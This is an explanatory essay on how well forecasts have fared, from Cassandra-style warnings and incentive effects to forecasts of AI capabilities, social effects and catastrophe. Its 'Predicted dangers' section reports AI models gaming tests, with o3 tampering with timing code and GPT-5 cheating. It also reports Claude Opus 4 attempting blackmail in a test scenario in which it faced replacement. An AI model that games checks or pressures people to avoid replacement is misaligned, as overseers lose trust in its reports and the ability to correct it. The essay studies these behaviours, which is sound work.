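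Meredith Whitney was a little-known bank analyst when she predicted, on October 31, 2007, that Citigroup would have to cut its dividend. It did so in January, and the NZ Herald was soon calling her "the rock star of Wall Street". In December 2010 she predicted a wave of defaults by American cities and states. Fortune's *Meredith Whitney was right* (2012) quotes the forecast as "fifty to a hundred sizable defaults", worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and reports that investors then pulled about $14 billion out of municipal bond funds in about six weeks. Whitney expected many of the defaults within a year, but CNNMoney's *Municipal bond meltdown* puts 2011 defaults at less than $1 billion. Her knowledge of banks did not extend to city budgets, and investors had no record of her municipal forecasts to check.

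### Can one recognize a sound warning?

Richard Clarke and R.P. Eddy, who both worked on the White House National Security Council, tried to work out which warnings deserve attention. Clarke and Eddy (2017), in *Warnings*, study seven disasters that an expert had foreseen, including the flooding of New Orleans in Hurricane Katrina, the Fukushima nuclear accident and Bernard Madoff's investment fraud. They call such experts Cassandras, after the Trojan princess whose true prophecies nobody believed. From these cases they derive a "Cassandra coefficient", which Garber (2017), in a review of *Warnings*, describes as a guide of 24 factors that an analyst weighs by judgment, without a formula. The factors fall into four groups:

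- The warner: proven technical expertise, reliance on data, a sense of personal responsibility, and often an off-putting personality.
- The decision makers: too many other problems, no clear responsibility, or too little expertise to follow the argument.
- The threat: above all, that nothing like it has happened before.
- The critics: for example, experts who share a mistaken consensus.

One objection is that Clarke and Eddy started from disasters and looked back for someone who had been right. Clarke told Big Think that investigations after a disaster almost always turned up such a person. But if a thousand experts each have a 1 percent chance of issuing a particular warning, about ten will have issued it before the disaster even if none of them knows anything.

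Suppose that 10 out of 200 warnings are true and the criteria fit 9 of those 10. If the criteria also fit 60 percent of the 190 false warnings, only 7 percent of the warnings that pass will be true. If they fit 10 percent of the false ones, 32 percent will be true. We can't tell from the disasters in the book which percentage is closer to the real one.

Some false warnings would have passed easily. Ehrlich was an established scientist who used population data, felt responsible for alerting the public and predicted famine on an unprecedented scale. Whitney's expertise and personality can't have changed much between her right forecast and her wrong one. Many of the other factors, such as a crowded agenda, explain why officials might ignore a warning, whether or not it is true.

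Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2018) applies the criteria to the Madoff case, one of the book's own examples, and concludes that they would have given the warnings somewhat low priority. For other warnings, the answer was often "maybe". The reviewer, an investor, also says that thousands of people as competent as the book's Citigroup Cassandra issue warnings about companies, and that the correct warnings look too much like the incorrect ones to be useful.

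Clarke and Eddy acknowledge that most predictions of doom deserve to be ignored. They also applied their method to seven warnings about the future, including one about a pandemic, and COVID-19 arrived within three years. This is weak support for their method, because four influenza pandemics had occurred in the previous hundred years. At that rate, a new one has about an 11 percent chance of starting in any three years, which was reason enough to prepare.

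The most useful part of their advice is to examine the data and whether critics can answer it. Clarke says his Cassandras asked people to find fault with their data, and nobody could. In Japan, the evidence included a huge tsunami in 869 that existing precautions did not account for. Officials could have checked that evidence without judging anyone's character.

### Separating incentives from horizon and measurement

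Incentives, feedback and good measurement often occur together. Kahneman and Klein's examples of experts who know their limits come from professions with "standard methods, clear feedback, and direct consequences for error", so one can't tell from them which of the three matters most. Other cases partly separate their effects. Currency forecasters can earn fortunes by being right and see their errors at once, but they barely beat a forecast of no change. Climate modelers of the 1970s had no comparable reward and waited decades to see the results, but their forecasts did well. A strong reward for accuracy is therefore neither necessary nor enough for success. However, rewarding forecasters for a particular answer can ruin an otherwise good forecast, as the rail figures suggest.

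The two American weather forecasters allow a closer comparison. In the Northeast, Bickel and colleagues could match their forecasts for the same places and hours. The skill scores for October to March, measured against the average frequency of rain, were:

| Days ahead | National Weather Service | The Weather Channel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.27 |

The commercial forecaster scored between 0.05 and 0.09 worse than the public one. Forecast horizon made a larger difference: looking two days further ahead worsened the public forecaster's score by 0.14. The gap between the two forecasters may not be due to incentives, because they also used different tools.

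In *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022), Flyvbjerg proposes that political pressure is the main source of bias in big projects and honest misjudgment is the main source in small ones. Comparing big and small projects would only partly test this, because big projects also take longer and are harder to estimate.

Toll roads would make a better test. A company bidding to build one gains from a high traffic forecast, while a bank lending the money loses if the forecast is too high. Researchers could compare forecasts that bidders and banks commissioned for the same roads in the same year, from consultants using similar models. The horizon and the quality of measurement would be nearly the same, so if the banks' forecasts were consistently more accurate, incentives would be the likely reason.

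That still wouldn't measure the effect of learning, which requires an experiment. Researchers could give 400 people the same weekly questions, pay half of them for accuracy and the other half for how many readers follow them, and show half of each group their results every week. If pay for accuracy improved only the forecasts of people who saw their results, incentives would work mainly by making people learn from their errors. If it helped people who didn't see their results just as much, they could probably already make better forecasts but had lacked a reason to give them.

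## The record of forecasts about AI

Forecasts about AI cover what AI systems will be able to do, how they will change society, and whether they will cause a catastrophe. People have forecast capabilities since the 1950s, and the deadlines for many of those forecasts have passed. The record for social effects covers only a few years. Almost no forecasts of catastrophe can be scored yet, because no catastrophe has happened and most of the deadlines are decades away. Forecasting capabilities well does not show that someone can forecast catastrophes.

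### Human-level AI, forecast since 1955

In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and two colleagues proposed a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, where they thought ten researchers could make a significant advance in two months on problems such as getting machines to use language and improve themselves. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, call this forecast wildly inaccurate but say it would have seemed the most reliable estimate at the time. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued in the 1960s that the field's methods would soon stall, was much closer to the truth, although he was an outsider with weaker credentials in the field.

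The mathematician I. J. Good pushed back his forecast for AI, as Muehlhauser documents. In 1959, Good guessed that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of one and a half. In 1970, he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994. Over those 11 years, his central estimate moved 15 years later, from 1979 to 1994, though he was describing slightly different machines.

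The early optimism was less widespread than people now remember. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 42 percent thought that human-level machines were more than 50 years away. A 1970 magazine article quoted Minsky as predicting such machines in three to eight years, and the forecast is still often repeated, but he denied having said it.

Armstrong and colleagues found that the dates people gave for human-level AI varied widely, with no visible difference between experts and others. They also had volunteers check the forecasts Ray Kurzweil had published in 1999. The volunteers' ratings of accuracy were surprisingly high, though far below Kurzweil's own.

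### Forecasts from computing power

Forecasters could measure computing power. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec compared the retina with computer programs that did a similar job, scaled up to the whole brain, and concluded that a machine would need about 10 trillion operations per second to match the brain. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed by 2010 and $1,000 computers by 2030. Supercomputers reached it around 2000 and $1,000 computers around 2017, but neither could think like a person. His estimate covered the computation needed to run a mind, but not the far larger amount needed to train one.

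Kurzweil used a higher figure for the brain, 20 quadrillion operations per second, and expected a $1,000 computer to reach it by 2019. Computers at that price turned out to be hundreds of times slower. He also expected a machine to pass for human in conversation by 2029, and language models were already doing so in five-minute tests in 2025. His forecast about conversation has held up much better than the hardware forecast he based it on.

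In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy. She based her estimates on several comparisons with biology, which she called anchors. The lowest was the computation a brain performs during one human upbringing, about 10²⁴ operations (roughly 10¹⁵ a second for 10⁹ seconds, or about 30 years). The highest was all the computation in animal brains over the course of evolution, about 10⁴¹ operations. She gave most of the weight to estimates in between.

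The anchors span 17 powers of ten, or 56 doublings. Even if available computation doubled every year, it would reach the highest anchor 56 years after the lowest. Cotra first put her median at about 2050, then moved it to 2040 two years later. Developers had passed 10²⁴ operations by 2022 without transforming the economy, so the lowest anchor was too low, as she had expected. The growth of computing power is well measured, but the amount needed is still mostly a guess, so this method has the same weakness as Herbert Simon's chess forecast.

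### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on a shared blog about how advanced AI would arrive. Hanson took an outside view, based on past changes in economic growth. The human economy had doubled roughly every 250,000 years under hunting, every 900 years under farming and every 15 years under industry, so each transition had sped up growth 60- to 280-fold. Another such transition would make the economy double every few weeks or months. Yudkowsky thought this reference class was useless because none of those transitions had altered the minds making the improvements. He reasoned from a feedback loop in which an AI improves its own design, gets better at improving it, and soon surpasses everyone else.

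Two transitions are a small sample. Armstrong and colleagues add that if the climate had been different or Europe had lacked coal, farming and industry could have started at other times and spread at other speeds. So the pattern may be an accident of history. Yudkowsky's mechanism was plausible, but nobody had measured how strong the feedback was.

Hanson and Yudkowsky were both wrong about the form AI would take. Hanson expected that computer copies of scanned human brains would probably come first, and that other kinds of AI would advance slowly by accumulating specialized knowledge. Yudkowsky thought that a small team with a few deep insights might succeed on modest hardware, and he had little faith in neural networks. Instead, companies trained enormous neural networks on human writing at great expense. A single system can now translate, program and do mathematics, so Yudkowsky was closer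 on generality. Hanson was closer on competition, since several companies have stayed within months of each other.

### Surveys of researchers and a tournament

In 2016 Katja Grace asked 352 AI researchers when AI would reach each of 32 milestones. Alexander graded the answers in 2023 in *Through a Glass Darkly* and found no bias in either direction. The researchers had been too optimistic on six milestones and too pessimistic on six, and only one result fell outside their 90 percent range. They had picked the right year for AI to write a high school history essay.

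Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, and this time the forecasts were poor. Nine milestones came sooner than the median forecast, and none came later. The researchers surveyed expected AI to win at poker in 2027, although a program had already beaten top players in 2019. ChatGPT appeared three months after the survey and met five milestones that they had expected to take four to ten years.

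Alexander suspects that researchers choose a number of years that sounds reasonable for a hard problem, whatever the date. Over the six years between the surveys, the median forecast moved back by three years. If he is right, the good result for 2016 was partly luck. The forecasts also depended far too much on how the question was worded. The 2016 group expected machines to do every task better than people by 2061, but did not expect them to be able to do every occupation until 2138. Their forecasts for mathematics have since failed badly. They expected AI to prove theorems worthy of the top journals in 2066, and it already does.

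In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records on short-term questions) made forecasts about AI. Both groups underestimated its progress. Across three benchmarks and the date AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6 percent, and superforecasters gave them 9.7 percent. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Experts had put the chance of that happening by 2025 at 8.6 percent, and superforecasters at 2.3 percent. Superforecasters usually start from base rates, which would explain their low probabilities if they took those rates from a period of slower progress.

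### One year ahead

Forecasts for 2025 did much better. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, scored 421 people's forecasts of AI test results for the end of that year. Most of them followed AI closely, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. The last column compares their median forecast with an assumption of no change.

| Test | Score when they forecast | Median forecast | Result | Skill |
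|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.40 |
| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.82 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.93 |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.00 |

(The starting scores include OpenAI's o3 model where Epoch AI gives a figure for it. Some people forecast before those figures appeared in the survey.)

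A forecast of no change is easy to beat when scores are rising fast, so these numbers exaggerate the forecasters' skill, and their reasons are more informative. On Cybench, where they were furthest off, several had reasoned from the test's difficulty instead of extending the trend, and others had expected companies to withhold good hacking scores. On SWE-Bench Verified, they expected fast progress for causal reasons, such as companies training specifically for that test, and their forecast was too high. People who expected human-level AI before 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later.

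*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, was further off on the same test. It predicted that the score would rise from 72 percent to 85 percent by mid-2025. The actual score was 74.5 percent, so the forecast's error was about four times the error from assuming no change. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on the scenario's measurable predictions had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. They later raised this estimate to about 75 percent, a pace at which a year of predicted progress takes 16 months.

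Both men helped write the scenario, and some of their grades depend on what they count as the forecast. The length of coding tasks that AI can complete grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of their model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they published, which contained an error. The fairer score is 0.66, because readers in 2025 saw the published curve.

### Time horizons

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, rates tasks by how long they take a skilled person. It fits a curve to a model's success rate on tasks of different lengths to find the length at which the model succeeds half the time, called the model's 50 percent time horizon. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, and a model usually finishes them much faster than a person would.

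In March 2025, the longest time horizon of any model was about an hour. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

The past year gives a good test of extrapolation. In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours, and the trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explains that she forecast 24 hours instead because progress might have sped up. When a new model reached an estimated 12 hours in February, she decided that 24 was much too low. By November her original forecast looked about right, although METR had changed the tasks in the meantime. It was far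 more accurate than assuming no change, and somewhat more accurate than the long-run trend.

A forecast from mechanism did worse in 2025. Companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding correct answers. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had found the arguments that this would cause a jump fairly compelling, and had thought it might mean a time horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5 came out that month with a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Progress did speed up, as the arguments implied, with a doubling time of about 135 days compared with 185 the year before, but the arguments could not show how large the speedup would be.

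The same mechanism was more useful for predicting where progress would be fastest, since reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI found an acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, which fit that description. Judgment has lagged, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful. A trend line through programming scores could not have shown this difference.

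The exact horizons are less certain than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that different ways of handling the human completion times changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent, while counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. Equal multiples of the time horizon also don't represent equal progress. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The trend also can't show where it will end, because like other such growth curves it has not yet slowed, which is why METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives no ceiling.

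It is also unclear how well the measure applies to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons at 80 percent success with data from inside OpenAI and Google. Horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured for the same models, and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap arises because METR's tasks are clearly specified and its human testers are new to them, whereas company staff know their projects and may give a model tasks that nobody could complete. But a forecaster who takes a horizon of 27 hours to mean that a model can do three days of an employee's normal work will expect far too much.

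### A causal model that was too cautious

The AI Futures Project also maintains a model of how AI speeds up AI research, the feedback at the center of Yudkowsky's argument. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, infer that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speedup by November was under 4 percent in even the most aggressive version of their model.

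So the group overestimated the pace of progress in 2025 and then underestimated this part of 2026, even though its model included the right feedback. It has since moved its dates both earlier and later. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November, the whole group expected AI to replace human researchers at a leading company during 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down.

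The surprise depends heavily on one estimate that outsiders can't check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

### Effects on society

The people who forecast the 2025 test scores were less accurate about revenue and public opinion. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined yearly revenue of $16 billion by the end of the year, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Many assumed revenue would double or triple, as it had before, but even tripling from the true starting point of about $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion. They overestimated public concern about technology, expecting 2 percent of Americans to name it as the country's most important problem, up from about 0.4 percent.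 The result was about 0.6 percent, so a forecast of no change would have been much closer.

*Situational Awareness*, an essay that former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024, shows a similar split between technology and politics. Matthews, a former skeptic, notes in *The AI people have been right a lot* that Aschenbrenner projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026, and that the actual figure was on course for $650 to $700 billion. Dubach found in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that most of the essay's forecasts about technology and infrastructure had come true by May 2026, while its political forecasts were less accurate. For example, Aschenbrenner expected tighter export controls, but the government loosened them.

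Other graders divided the essay into different sets of predictions. *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* counts three major predictions on track, one wrong, two open and two too early to grade. The wrong prediction was that freely available models would fall far behind. For *How did Leopold do?*, Anthropic's AI model Claude did most of the checking.

The longest record that includes social effects comes from the State of AI Report, an annual industry review that makes about ten predictions for the following year and grades the previous ones. Of 69 graded predictions, 33 were right, 13 were partly right and 23 were wrong. If partly right counts as wrong, someone who bet against every prediction would have won 36 of the 69 bets. Many of the predictions were of unusual events, as Finley's tornado warnings were, so losing to that strategy doesn't make them worthless. But nobody has estimated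 how unusual the events were, so the hit rate isn't enough to measure the forecasters' skill.

An analysis of the forecasts up to 2024, counting partly right ones as half correct, found 75 percent accuracy on what companies would do and 38 percent each on geopolitics and investment. Many of the wrong forecasts predicted events too early. In 2018 the report predicted that Asian chip makers would become part of the trade conflict between the United States and China within a year, but this didn't happen until about 2022. In the newest batch, two of the ten forecasts were fully correct, the lowest share of any batch.

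### Predicted dangers

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that an AI with almost any goal would tend to protect itself, gather resources and resist changes to its goal, because these would help it achieve the goal. Armstrong and colleagues thought the argument worked much better as a warning of what could happen than as a statement of what must happen. Other researchers warned that an AI trained to earn a high score would look for ways to get the score without doing the task.

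Models now do this. In 2025 METR found that OpenAI's o3 had cheated in about 30 percent of its attempts at a set of research tasks, for instance by tampering with the code that timed its program. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) also describes many cases of cheating by GPT-5, though METR judged that the model was unlikely to be strategically underperforming, which would have been a more worrying kind of deception. In 2026 the cheating reached real systems. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) links to OpenAI's account of a breach of its research infrastructure that July, during tests of hacking ability.

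These cases show that the warning about scores was right in direction. The researchers gave the warning in advance and named the cause, and nothing in the history of ordinary software suggested that programs would find ways around their tests. The cases are much weaker evidence that AI systems will pursue hidden goals of their own over long periods, since a model can cheat on a task without having any goal beyond a good score.

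Experiments on self-protection are harder to interpret. In 2025 Anthropic gave models from several companies control of a fictional firm's email, along with news that the firm would replace them and evidence of an executive's affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail the executive in 96 percent of runs, but the researchers had designed the scenario to leave few other options. When they asked the model to consider whether it was being tested, it attempted blackmail in 55 percent of the runs where it said the situation was real and 6.5 percent of those where it said it was being tested. These results confirm that the behavior can occur, but they don't measure how often it would occur in normal use.

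The 2025 survey came closest to scoring forecasts of danger. It asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models, and the median forecasts were 60 percent for cybersecurity, 65 percent for autonomy, and 30 percent for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. Answering 50 percent each time would have scored slightly better, with a mean squared error of 0.25 instead of 0.26, but three questions are too few to judge the forecasters. The ratings also describe what a model could help someone do, so they too are closer to measuring capabilities than harm.

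The median expert in the 2022 tournament thought AI was about eight times as likely to cause human extinction by 2100 as the median superforecaster did. The years since then can't settle the disagreement, because both groups expected them to pass without a catastrophe. If the risk is spread evenly over the period, someone who gives a catastrophe a 10 percent chance by 2100 would expect four years without one with 99.5 percent probability, and someone who gives it a 1 percent chance would expect the same with 99.95 percent probability. Accuracy on the questions that have already been resolved doesn't help either, because the tournament's organizers found no relationship between how accurate people's near-term forecasts were and how much long-term risk they saw.

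## The opposing lessons drawn by people worried about AI and by skeptics

Nobody can yet score forecasts of an AI catastrophe, so both sides of the debate argue from older warnings, often the same ones. People who worry about AI point to warnings that the public ignored, while skeptics point to predicted disasters that never happened.

### The argument for taking the warnings seriously

No single text contains the whole argument, but several writers together make this one:

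1. Nobody has seen machines become more capable than people, so there is no large set of similar cases that could show a catastrophe to be unlikely.
2. Respected institutions often say nothing about a coming change, so their silence is weak evidence that it won't happen.
3. A small group expected AI to become powerful when most institutions ignored the idea, and the group was right.
4. Something that grows exponentially can look harmless until shortly before it changes everyone's life.
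5. Governments and the public should therefore take the group's warnings of catastrophe seriously now.

The point about missing cases comes from Yudkowsky and Kokotajlo. In *Taboo “Outside View”*, Kokotajlo (2021) argued that the outside view got its good reputation from the use of reference classes, but that people now also apply the term to things like extrapolating a trend, deferring to a crowd, and distrusting an idea because it sounds like science fiction. He guessed that only a fifth of uses involved a reference class. Evidence that base rates improve forecasts doesn't support these other habits, so he wanted people to drop the term and name the method they were using. Yudkowsky added that a reference class needs a large sample and an especially close match.

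One reader objected that the distinction had often led to better predictions, and that misuse is a poor reason to give up a useful word. That is a fair defense of the word, but it doesn't undermine Kokotajlo's demand that people name their method. That demand is just as awkward for people worried about AI, who also rely on loose analogies.

In 2015, Matthews attended a conference of effective altruists as a journalist and criticized their interest in AI. Effective altruists try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. He reasoned that if AI were so important, computer scientists would be issuing joint statements and insurers would be preparing for a shock, so he took their silence as a sign that it wasn't. He now thinks these groups are worse at forecasting than he had assumed, or have less reason to try.

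Suppose 10 percent of long-range warnings are true, and institutions stay silent about 80 percent of the true ones and 95 percent of the false ones. Silence then lowers the chance that a warning is true from 10 percent to 8.6 percent. That drop is small, so Matthews was right to stop treating silence as a refutation. But silence doesn't make a warning more likely to be true, because institutions ignore false warnings even more often than true ones.

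The point about exponential growth is the most popular. Shumer (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI*, asked readers to think back to February 2020, when few people worried about a virus that changed the world within about three weeks. Shumer, who runs an AI company, thinks AI is now in the same "this seems overblown" phase. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026) attributes people's repeated underestimates of AI to "exponential blindness". In its example, researchers argued that growth in AI's time horizons was about to level off, and two companies released models that kept to the trend the same day.

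### The argument for doubting them

The skeptics' argument also comes from several writers:

1. For a century, people have predicted that technology would soon destroy civilization, and it has not.
2. Long-range forecasters have a poor record, and that includes the circle in which much of the worry about AI began.
3. An AI catastrophe has no reference class and no tested theory behind it, so any probability for it is a guess.
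4. Earlier general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and the internet, changed society without escaping human control.
5. Governments should therefore not impose costly restrictions because of these forecasts.

Ben Landau-Taylor's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, 2026) describes a pattern of failed prophecies that he dates to the First World War. In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, told Parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilization, mainly through attacks from the air. Later generations feared radioactive fallout, overpopulation, exhausted resources, pollution, nuclear winter and global warming. According to Landau-Taylor, forecasters moved from "possible" to "soon" without justification each time, and the public lost interest after 20 or 30 years. He grants that each forecast should be judged on its merits, and that technology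 has become more destructive since 1918.

Dan Luu, the critic who graded the futurists strictly, found that the worst of them applied a few big ideas to everything. In 2001, for example, Ray Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that the annual gain would exceed a full year within ten years. The actual annual gain was 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. In 2016 Kurzweil expected to reach that point by 2029, so his predicted date had slipped by 18 years in 15 years. Luu thinks Kurzweil went wrong by looking at the shape of the life expectancy curve instead of what was driving it.

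*A Double Feature on The Extropians* (Tabarrok, 2023) examines an online group of the 1990s whose members included Yudkowsky, Hanson and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. By 1996 the group had covered much of today's debate about AI risk. In 1995 seven members estimated when people would have indefinite lifespans and machines that eat asteroids and reproduce. Matthews cites the group's record as a case of speculation going badly wrong. One of the group's founders, writing in the Roots of Progress newsletter, instead stresses how many ideas that now seem prophetic came up on its email list. Both descriptions can be true, because a group that discusses many strange ideas will be early on the few that work.

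Hanson argued in his debate with Yudkowsky that new theories are too easy to invent, so forecasters should prefer concepts that people have already tested on familiar cases. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor apply a similar standard to probabilities in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They accept a probability if it is justified by past cases, a reliable model, or the forecaster's record. Probabilities for asteroid impacts meet this standard because scientists have observed thousands of small impacts, can extrapolate to large ones, and can calculate how large an impact would cause a global catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a probability of AI extinction can't be justified in any of the three ways.

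### Five episodes and their two readings

The skeptics' best example is Ehrlich's forecast of famines, which left out how farmers would respond. Karpf's *The Two Bets* defends the alarmists of that period by arguing that conditions may have improved because environmental regulations worked. The skeptics overlook that fear of famine helped pay for the new wheat, but Karpf's defense doesn't help Ehrlich, who had ruled out any such rescue. Whether the same lesson applies to AI depends on why the response worked. A shortage of food or copper raises the price, which rewards anyone who relieves it. Customers also reward companies for AI that follows instructions, but they have little reason to pay extra for preventing harm to strangers.

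Y2K can look like a danger that people averted by fixing software in time or, because poorly prepared countries had little trouble, like an expensive false alarm. Either way, it is a poor guide to AI. Programmers could find the faulty dates, knew how to correct them and had a fixed deadline. Nobody has a similar list of repairs for advanced AI. Without one, a real danger would be harder to remove, but it is also harder to prove that the danger is real.

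The comparison with COVID-19 has drawn the most replies. Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI*, object that the comparison encourages panic, and that even the response to the pandemic was badly calibrated. Pavón, in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*, points out that the virus spread regardless of institutions, while AI reaches people through markets, regulation and company purchasing. Neither reply mentions that the warning about COVID's exponential growth was correct.

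Shumer leaves out how many experts were already worried. On February 2, 2020, the *New York Times* reported that many leading infectious disease specialists expected a pandemic, and on February 25 the CDC warned Americans of severe disruption. LessWrong, a forum where people have long discussed AI risk, published its most prominent call to prepare three days later. The episode is therefore a better example of the public being slow to listen to experts than of outsiders predicting better than experts.

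The ozone hole is the best example for people worried about AI. Scientists warned of the damage, governments signed a treaty in 1987, and industry replaced the chemicals. Palladium lists this among the problems that industry solved and doesn't mention the treaty. But the problem was unusually easy to solve, since few companies made the chemicals, substitutes were available, and instruments could measure the damage. The United States took a cheap precaution in 1978, when the evidence was mainly theoretical, by banning most aerosol sprays containing these chemicals. The treaty, which was more expensive, came two years after scientists reported the hole.

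Skeptics cite early promises about AI as a reason to expect disappointment. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, attributes the field's habit of bold prediction partly to the vagueness of its basic concepts. People worried about AI answer that many of the promises came true late, and that in recent years forecasters have more often underestimated the pace of progress. Skeptics who consider only the record up to the 1970s miss this reversal. But the early optimists were also wrong about what a success would mean, since the computer that became chess champion could do nothing else. Because most of them were making promises rather than issuing warnings, their record is better evidence of how well people predict the timing of AI progress than of whether AI is dangerous.

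Both essays' arguments about AI depend on the examples they use, which is easy to test by substituting another episode. If Shumer had asked readers to think back to September 2014, when Ebola cases were doubling every few weeks, the same reasoning would have led them to expect far more cases than occurred. If Landau-Taylor had used the ozone hole as his main example, readers would have learned that a technological danger can be real and that governments can remove it.

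### Failed prophecies or great transitions

Suppose a skeptic puts AI in a class with eight failed forecasts of doom. Laplace's rule, which starts by treating every possible success rate as equally likely, gives the next forecast a chance of

(0 + 1) / (8 + 2) = 10 percent

It would take 99 failures in a row to bring the probability below 1 percent. The skeptic could reply that the rule starts much too high, since civilization has survived for thousands of years. That is reasonable, but then the low estimate comes mostly from the starting assumption rather than the eight failures.

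Hanson's reference class contains two cases, the transitions to farming and industry. Both transformed the economy and neither caused human extinction, so they give reason to expect enormous change from AI but little evidence about whether it would cause a catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, prefer to compare AI to electricity and the internet. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens replies that Narayanan and Kapoor may be roughly right about jobs in 2035, but that AI could still change human life more than any earlier technology.

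Narayanan and Kapoor had argued a year earlier that human extinction from AI has no reference class. If past cases can't show that AI is dangerous, they can't show that it is safe either, so the comparison with electricity needs a causal argument to support it. Their causal argument is that companies have to build products, reorganize work and satisfy regulators before a new ability changes the economy. But in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they acknowledge that an attacker doesn't have to wait for any of this. Their argument about slow adoption is therefore much stronger for jobs than for misuse.

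### Does being right about capabilities earn trust about catastrophe?

Matthews now trusts the people who foresaw AI's importance "much, much more". *Futurism's Track Record* gives a reason to limit that trust. It reports an impression, based on reading many old predictions, that futurists judged what would become technically possible far better than educated opinion did, but showed little ability to predict the long-term social consequences. Arrhenius is an example. He calculated the warming well but expected it to be pleasant.

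Skeptics go too far, however, if they conclude that success on capabilities has no bearing on the risk. Suppose that in 2015 a skeptic gave AI a 10 percent chance of becoming powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, people a 20 percent chance of then losing control of it, and a 25 percent chance that nobody would regain control in time. The risk of catastrophe was

0.10 × 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.5 percent

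If AI's progress raises the first number to 90 percent, the risk rises ninefold to 4.5 percent, even though the skeptic trusts the worried side no more than before about losing control.

*A case for nuanced risk assessment* defends probabilities, arguing that they let people track who forecasts AI progress well. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that track records can't reveal who exaggerates small risks, such as those of rare disasters. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1 percent. They calculate that it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts, scored by squared error, to show reliably that the other is better.

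This greatly overstates the difficulty, because their two forecasters answer different questions, so luck in the outcomes hides the small difference in skill. If both answer the same questions, about 80,000 are enough. If every question is about an event with a true probability below 1 percent, about 800 are enough, since the exaggerator expects eight of the events to happen and only about four do. Narayanan and Kapoor are still right about AI, because nobody has hundreds of resolved questions about extinction, and skill at judging the risk of floods or bank failures might not carry over to judging the risk of extinction.

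### Extinction forecasts and survivors

Every forecast of human extinction whose date has passed was wrong. Survivors would see only failed forecasts whether the danger had been large or small, because nobody would be alive to record a correct one.

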